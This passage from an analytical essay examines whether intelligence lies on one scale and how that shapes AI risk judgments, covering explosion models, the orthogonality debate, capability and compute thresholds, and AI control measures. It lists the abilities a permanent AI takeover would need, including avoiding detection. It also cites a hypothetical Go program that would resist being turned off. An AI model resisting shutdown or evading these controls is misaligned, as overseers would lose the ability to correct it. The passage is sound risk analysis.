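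As with Alexander's brain sizes, comparing by ratios and comparing by differences lead to opposite conclusions, and here the choice affects the forecast. If chips had designed their successors, and their design ability had risen in proportion to their number of transistors, they would have had three million times the ability for a task that had become 18 times harder, and progress would have sped up enormously. So research getting harder is not enough on its own to prevent an explosion.

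Thorstad's case depends more on his claim that ability does not rise in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues (2022) on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

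This is good evidence that more computing power brings diminishing returns in those fields, but whether progress is linear again depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Chess programs gained 43 points a year up to 2006, which raised their odds against a fixed opponent by about 28 per cent a year. Their progress was linear in Elo points but exponential in odds, and neither scale is the true measure of chess ability or of intelligence.

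Thorstad also challenged believers in an explosion to name a measure of performance that shows sustained exponential growth. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, is now a reasonable candidate. METR estimated in 2025 that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. But AI companies were also spending exponentially more on computing power and staff over those years, so the trend doesn't show what AI would achieve by improving itself.

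His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Steps that nobody can speed up limit the whole process, as they did for Pinker's waiting scientists. AI research has such steps too, such as building chips, supplying electricity and waiting for experiments to finish.

Thorstad criticises Chalmers for offering only one observation in support of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. This second point is a fair objection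 to using intelligence as the quantity that grows. It is weaker against the version of Chalmers's argument that uses programming ability, although Thorstad notes that nobody has shown that Turing's lead in design ability was small.

### Measuring the pace of research

Recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly estimate how much an AI speeds up research rather than how intelligent it is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human research labour would compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. This speed-up is measured in time, which has a zero and equal units, so ten years of progress in one year is a tenfold speed-up whatever kind of mind produces it.

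*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses a similar "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that an AI company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider what happens if AI takes over AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Their model uses the efficiency of AI software, which can be measured by the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The key number is *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

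If research proceeds in proportion to efficiency, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

The process accelerates if *r* is above 1. With an *r* of 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months if there were no physical limits, as in Bostrom's second case. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. This model already includes Thorstad's fishing pond, since *r* reflects how quickly good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson thought a value above 1 was plausible, but past data on software are sparse, and *r* will probably fall as the software approaches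 its limits.

Unlike the quantities in Bostrom's equation, those in these models can be estimated from data, but the models still have some of the problems of a single scale. Software efficiency may improve faster for mathematics than for planning experiments, so *r* depends on which kind of performance one measures. In the same model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, although Bostrom noted that extra minds help most with work that is easy to divide. A progress multiplier compares AI with what people would have done in the same time, which becomes guesswork once AI makes discoveries that people would never have made. A company also can't tell from its multiplier whether the next model will be better at hacking or at persuasion.

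### Can any intelligence have any goal?

An intelligence explosion would not by itself be dangerous if more intelligent machines always had better aims. Those who warn of danger therefore add Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so we can picture the thesis as a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other. For example, a very intelligent machine might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and might destroy us in the process.

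Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction of an intelligence explosion concerns general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The two claims combine into a valid argument only if they use the word in the same sense, and Müller and Cannon think that one of the claims is then false. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence, such as a Go program, has no information about anything beyond its board and poses no threat.

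Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. Those who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about things outside the game would never consider that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. The program could consider whether other things matter more than Go, but it would judge the question by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would usually keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such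 as a more powerful AI that offers the maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips to change its goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it refuses. The maximiser would then agree to the change.

Häggström is right that thinking about a goal doesn't guarantee changing it, but his argument works best for a machine with one clear final goal. He suggests that people change their aims partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be more like people in this respect than like a paperclip maximiser. If so, their behaviour after reflection would be harder to predict, but not necessarily safe. Häggström also leaves open whether there are moral facts that would motivate any machine that understood them.

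Neither side needs a single scale. In a footnote, Häggström calls intelligence multidimensional and says that increasing it means improving in at least one dimension without getting worse in any other. This kind of comparison, called dominance, doesn't require weighting the dimensions. Müller and Cannon also doubt that intelligence or goals have only one dimension.

Chalmers's version of the explosion avoids most of the ambiguity, because "programming ability" can replace "intelligence" in both claims. Excellent programmers have all sorts of goals, and it is hard to see why a machine's skill at writing AI software should depend on its goals. But Müller and Cannon could still ask how a machine superb at programming would come to understand banks, bribes and power stations. It would need other abilities to grow along with its programming, and the more of these it acquired, the more reason we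 would have to expect that it could also question its goals.

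## How does the idea of a single scale shape the assessment of AI risk?

The main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, including the argument for an intelligence explosion, do not require a single scale of intelligence. But picturing intelligence as a single line still affects how people judge the danger. It suggests that danger begins when AI passes the human level, and that one striking failure or feat shows how far along the line a system is. These inferences are unreliable when a system is far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

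### Does danger begin at the human level?

If intelligence is a single scale, "human-level" is a point on it, and any AI that keeps improving must pass that point at some moment. This makes it natural to think of AI as a harmless tool before that moment and a threat to human control afterwards. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published on their site AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked when it first exploded and had immediate effects on the world. They expect AGI's arrival to be less clear and its effects to be less immediate. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. If the human level were a definite point, well-informed people with access to the same model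 should have agreed more easily.

The point at which AI counts as matching human intelligence also moves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until a computer mastered it, and then decided that mastering chess was not enough. They repeat a quip attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

A system could also be dangerous well before it reached the human level overall. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from May 2026, calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk. An AI could add to this risk without acting on its own, by making it easier for a person to design and produce a pathogen. It could do this even if it lacked ordinary human abilities, such as being able to load a dishwasher.

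*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the danger as a gap between two quantities:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*).

The first quantity is AI's capability to do things with serious consequences at time *t*, and the second is society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt AI. According to the paper, control can be inadequate even if AI does not surpass humans in every domain. The formula is only schematic, since subtracting one quantity from the other requires a common unit and nobody has one. But it shows why no fixed point on the intelligence scale can mark the start of danger. For example, an AI that can exploit an old software flaw threatens a hospital only if the hospital has not updated its computers.

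Narayanan and Kapoor go too far, however, when they say that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Suppose an attacker must complete five steps, and AI gradually raises the chance of success at each step from 20 per cent to 50 and then 80. The chance of completing all five rises from about one in 3,000 to one in 32, and then to about one in three. Steady progress in one field can therefore make a particular kind of attack practical quite quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it.

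The idea of a single scale also encourages people to treat self-improving AI, AGI and superintelligence as successive stages. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that none of them implies the others. He compares AI researchers to explorers sailing towards Hawaii. From far away, the explorers can use one name for the whole group of islands, but as they get closer, they need to specify which island they mean.

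### One failure or one feat

Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that if intelligence lay on a single line, one mistake that no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would show that a program was nowhere near our level. This inference fails for a system with jagged abilities, and it can make a dangerous system look safe. A language model doesn't need to be able to load a washing machine to break into a bank's computers, so someone who watches it fail at laundry would be wrong to conclude that it poses no threat.

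An AI's failure at a task matters if the harm in question depends on the ability it lacks. A lasting takeover, for example, would depend on physical work. It is therefore useful to ask which kinds of harm each failure would prevent.

Conversely, a striking feat can lead people to overestimate an AI's other abilities. For example, they might infer from AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that it could also outwit a government. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such reasoning to treating the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards a moon landing. The comparison is too harsh for language models, because their scores in mathematics, programming and science tend to rise together. A feat in mathematics is therefore some evidence that a model can write good software, and perhaps break into it, but much weaker evidence that it can win people's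 trust.

Even on the right tasks, an accuracy score doesn't show how reliable an AI agent is. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70 per cent accuracy may succeed every time on 70 per cent of the tasks, or it may have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task. A company could safely use the first agent for the tasks it can do, but the second is of little use for work that has to be right. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

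He takes this as a reason to expect AI to work alongside people for now instead of replacing them. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt independently has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent. An AI too unreliable to keep a company's accounts might still manage to steal from it, if the failed attempts don't alert the company.

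### In defence of the line

Drawing intelligence as a line makes it easy to see that humans need not be the upper limit. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper compares people who expect AI to stop near the best human performance to someone who sees the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concludes that nothing in the universe can go faster.

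The reply also defends ranking minds by citing a partly joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. The paper adapts the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. The AI Futures Project says that, similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. It adds that anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

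The joke is a good reply to people who call superintelligence meaningless. But it works without a scale of size, because a jumbo jet is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person, and so is larger however we weight those measurements. Today's AI systems are more like the snake, which exceeds a person on some measurements but not others, so the joke doesn't help anyone say exactly how far along the scale a current model is.

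Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the opposite mistake. It argues that intelligence is a range of competencies that may be impossible to quantify, and that comparing machines with humans is therefore "a fool's errand". But evaluators can test whether an AI system is able to do something dangerous without measuring its intelligence.

### Intelligence and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades while people remain in control. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they reject the usual picture of species along a spectrum of intelligence because nobody can measure intelligence on one dimension. They add that AI's effects depend on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. They also argue that the "slippery concepts"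 of intelligence and superintelligence cloud people's reasoning about AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Their evidence comes from human history. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that people today have far more control over their surroundings than our distant ancestors had, although the two are nearly identical genetically. People gained this control with the same brains, as they acquired better tools.

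*AGI is not a milestone* applies the distinction to a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Some items in his description are capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. Others, such as ordering materials and directing experiments, depend on what people allow the system to do. An AI might know more medicine than any medical researcher and still be unable to do the job, because nobody should let it run large experiments on patients.

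Patel (2026) reaches a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* by examining a definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Donald Trump may be the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel answers that such people are powerful because millions of others accept their authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

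The puzzle arises only if we judge people by what they achieve, regardless of where they start. Legg and Hutter's formula scores every agent in the same environments, so a president would not score higher for having an army. But Patel is right that the starting position matters a great deal in the real world, and no test of intelligence measures it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence is necessary for power even if it is not sufficient. Powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire intelligent people, such as physicists. One of Patel's readers makes the better point that human leaders need authority to get people with different aims to cooperate, whereas thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI might cooperate without it.

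### Can an AI take power that nobody gave it?

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident mainly because they believe many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that an AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. Second Thoughts lists some methods they recommend: testing systems before release, monitoring them afterwards, installing automatic cut-offs, giving each system only the capabilities its job requires, and having simpler, more trusted AIs supervise the others.

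The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls will help while AI is close to the human level, but doubts they will work much beyond it. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. The project would prefer to build an AI that does not want to attack us. It also expects the boldest users to determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to buy AI systems for predicting disease, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions.

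The disagreement is partly about which abilities AI will have. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power works well for a system that is bad at hacking and persuasion, because its power is roughly what people choose to give it. But a system that is very good at either could obtain passwords, money or human helpers that nobody meant it to have, so the distinction is weakest for the abilities that cause most concern.

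Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that by May 2026 language models had overtaken the median public forecaster and were about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters, whom they were projected to match by mid-2027. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI could out-persuade debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly. Their prediction about persuasion may therefore still be literally true, but it is not very reassuring, since a fraudster also avoids asking for anything that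 the victim recognises as harmful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can never usefully be called more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, since every improvement in AI also improves the team. The teams may not need their human members for long. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted chess between teams of humans and computers, but by about 2013 the humans no longer added anything. For assessing risk, it makes sense to compare a dangerous AI with defenders who have their own AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but only if the defenders can trust their AI.

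Great harm, then, requires certain abilities together with certain kinds of access. The table gives a rough list for three cases.

| Harm | Abilities the AI would need | Access it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes a biological weapon with AI's help | Designing pathogens, solving laboratory problems | A willing person with a laboratory and materials |
| AI shuts down a power grid | Finding and exploiting software flaws | A network connection and time on computers |
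| AI takes control permanently | Strategy, hacking, persuasion, avoiding detection | Money, computers, and people or robots to maintain them |

The permanent takeover requires by far the broadest set of abilities, so it comes closest to what people usually mean by superintelligence. In the weapon scenario, a human attacker can make up for many of the AI's weaknesses.

### Thresholds by domain

AI companies' safety rules already resemble this table more than the intelligence line. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself, and sets "high" and "critical" levels for each. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated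 the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

Thresholds like these require a ranking of ability within biology, but not a comparison between biology and poetry. Even within biology, a model's abilities can be uneven. Making a weapon takes laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and help with one does little for a person who lacks the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the trial doesn't show that they are safe, but it does show that a company should test what people can do with a model as well as the model's knowledge.

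A list of domains can also omit a danger that nobody has thought of, and testing may come too late. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that its tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

### Thresholds by computing power

Lawmakers have preferred a single number, the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the Californian threshold in about 116 days and the European one in under 12.

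Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, can be measured on a single scale, and twice as many operations is twice as much compute. A company can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test. More compute has also tended to make language models better at most things, so it is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve attention.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger, though. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year as methods improved, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below California's threshold, and would fall below Europe's a year later. Training compute also doesn't measure how many copies of a model someone runs, and OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. And a small model that specialises in biology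 could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Both laws use criteria besides compute. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and numbers of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. California uses compute to decide which models its law covers, then defines catastrophic risk by particular harms, including expert-level help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The compute threshold selects models for scrutiny, as a weight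 limit selects lorries for inspection, but the models' risks still have to be assessed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

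The call doesn't define superintelligence, but an accompanying note describes what many companies hope to build as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to dominance, so it doesn't require a single scale from animals to machines. It is also stricter than many definitions of AGI, because the machine has to beat the best human in nearly every field.

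A ban defined this way would not cover most of the dangers in the table above. A model could help terrorists make a weapon, or excel at hacking but be poor at half of all other tasks, without outperforming all humans at essentially everything. The signatories can reply that the statement targets one danger and that other rules can deal with the rest.

Enforcing a ban on development is harder because the ban has to apply before the system exists, when nobody can test whether it outperforms anyone. Inspectors would need some sign that a project was heading toward such a system, such as its training compute, its results in particular domains or the company's stated aims. The statement describes what to prevent, but a government would still need the cruder measures to enforce a ban.

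### Do realists and pluralists fear different things?

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that people's views of intelligence shape their fears about AI. Realists, who believe in one universal kind of intelligence, see superintelligence as the main risk and look for a single way to make AI safe. Pluralists, who believe in many kinds, see separate threats in separate fields, such as misinformation, lost jobs and biased decisions in criminal justice. They add that the division is not clear-cut and that many researchers worry about both kinds of risk.

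Some of the best-known positions fit this pattern, but others do not.

| | Puts takeover by AI first | Puts other harms first |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks minds can be ranked, at least roughly | Bostrom | *AI is Not Normal Technology* |
| Denies that intelligence is one quantity | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow an ordering, as when we say that a person is smarter than a mouse. It takes the possibility of rogue AI seriously, but calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence is a scalar but still expect machines to be able to outclass us decisively.

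Both positions are consistent. A realist may think that helping a terrorist requires less intelligence than defeating humanity. AI would then be able to help a terrorist first, and the terrorist would supply the goal. Someone who expected AI to reach that level in 2027, and a takeover no earlier than 2035, would have good reason to work on the risk from biological weapons first.

A pluralist who fears a takeover only has to believe that one AI system, or several working together, could acquire the particular abilities and access that a takeover requires. Pluralism even adds a reason for concern, because if abilities have no fixed order, an AI could become superb at hacking while still making foolish mistakes elsewhere, and those mistakes might persuade people that it was harmless. Oldenburg and colleagues ask how pluralists could assess such a danger if human measures don't apply to machines.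 One answer is to test for the danger directly, for example by checking whether a given system can break into a network. This test works however alien the system's methods are.

Realism doesn't imply an AI takeover either. A claim about how well a system can pursue goals doesn't establish whether it has any of its own, although Oldenburg and colleagues describe realists as expecting advanced systems to develop coherent goals and pursue them across many domains. People who don't believe in superintelligence can still worry about AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build it but could still do damage by trying.

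The two conceptions suggest different policies. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to favour rules based on a system's general capability, and pluralists favour rules for particular uses. They give the EU's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it sorts risks by where people use a system. The Act's rules on recruitment, education and policing do this, but its threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to a general-purpose model whatever people use it for.
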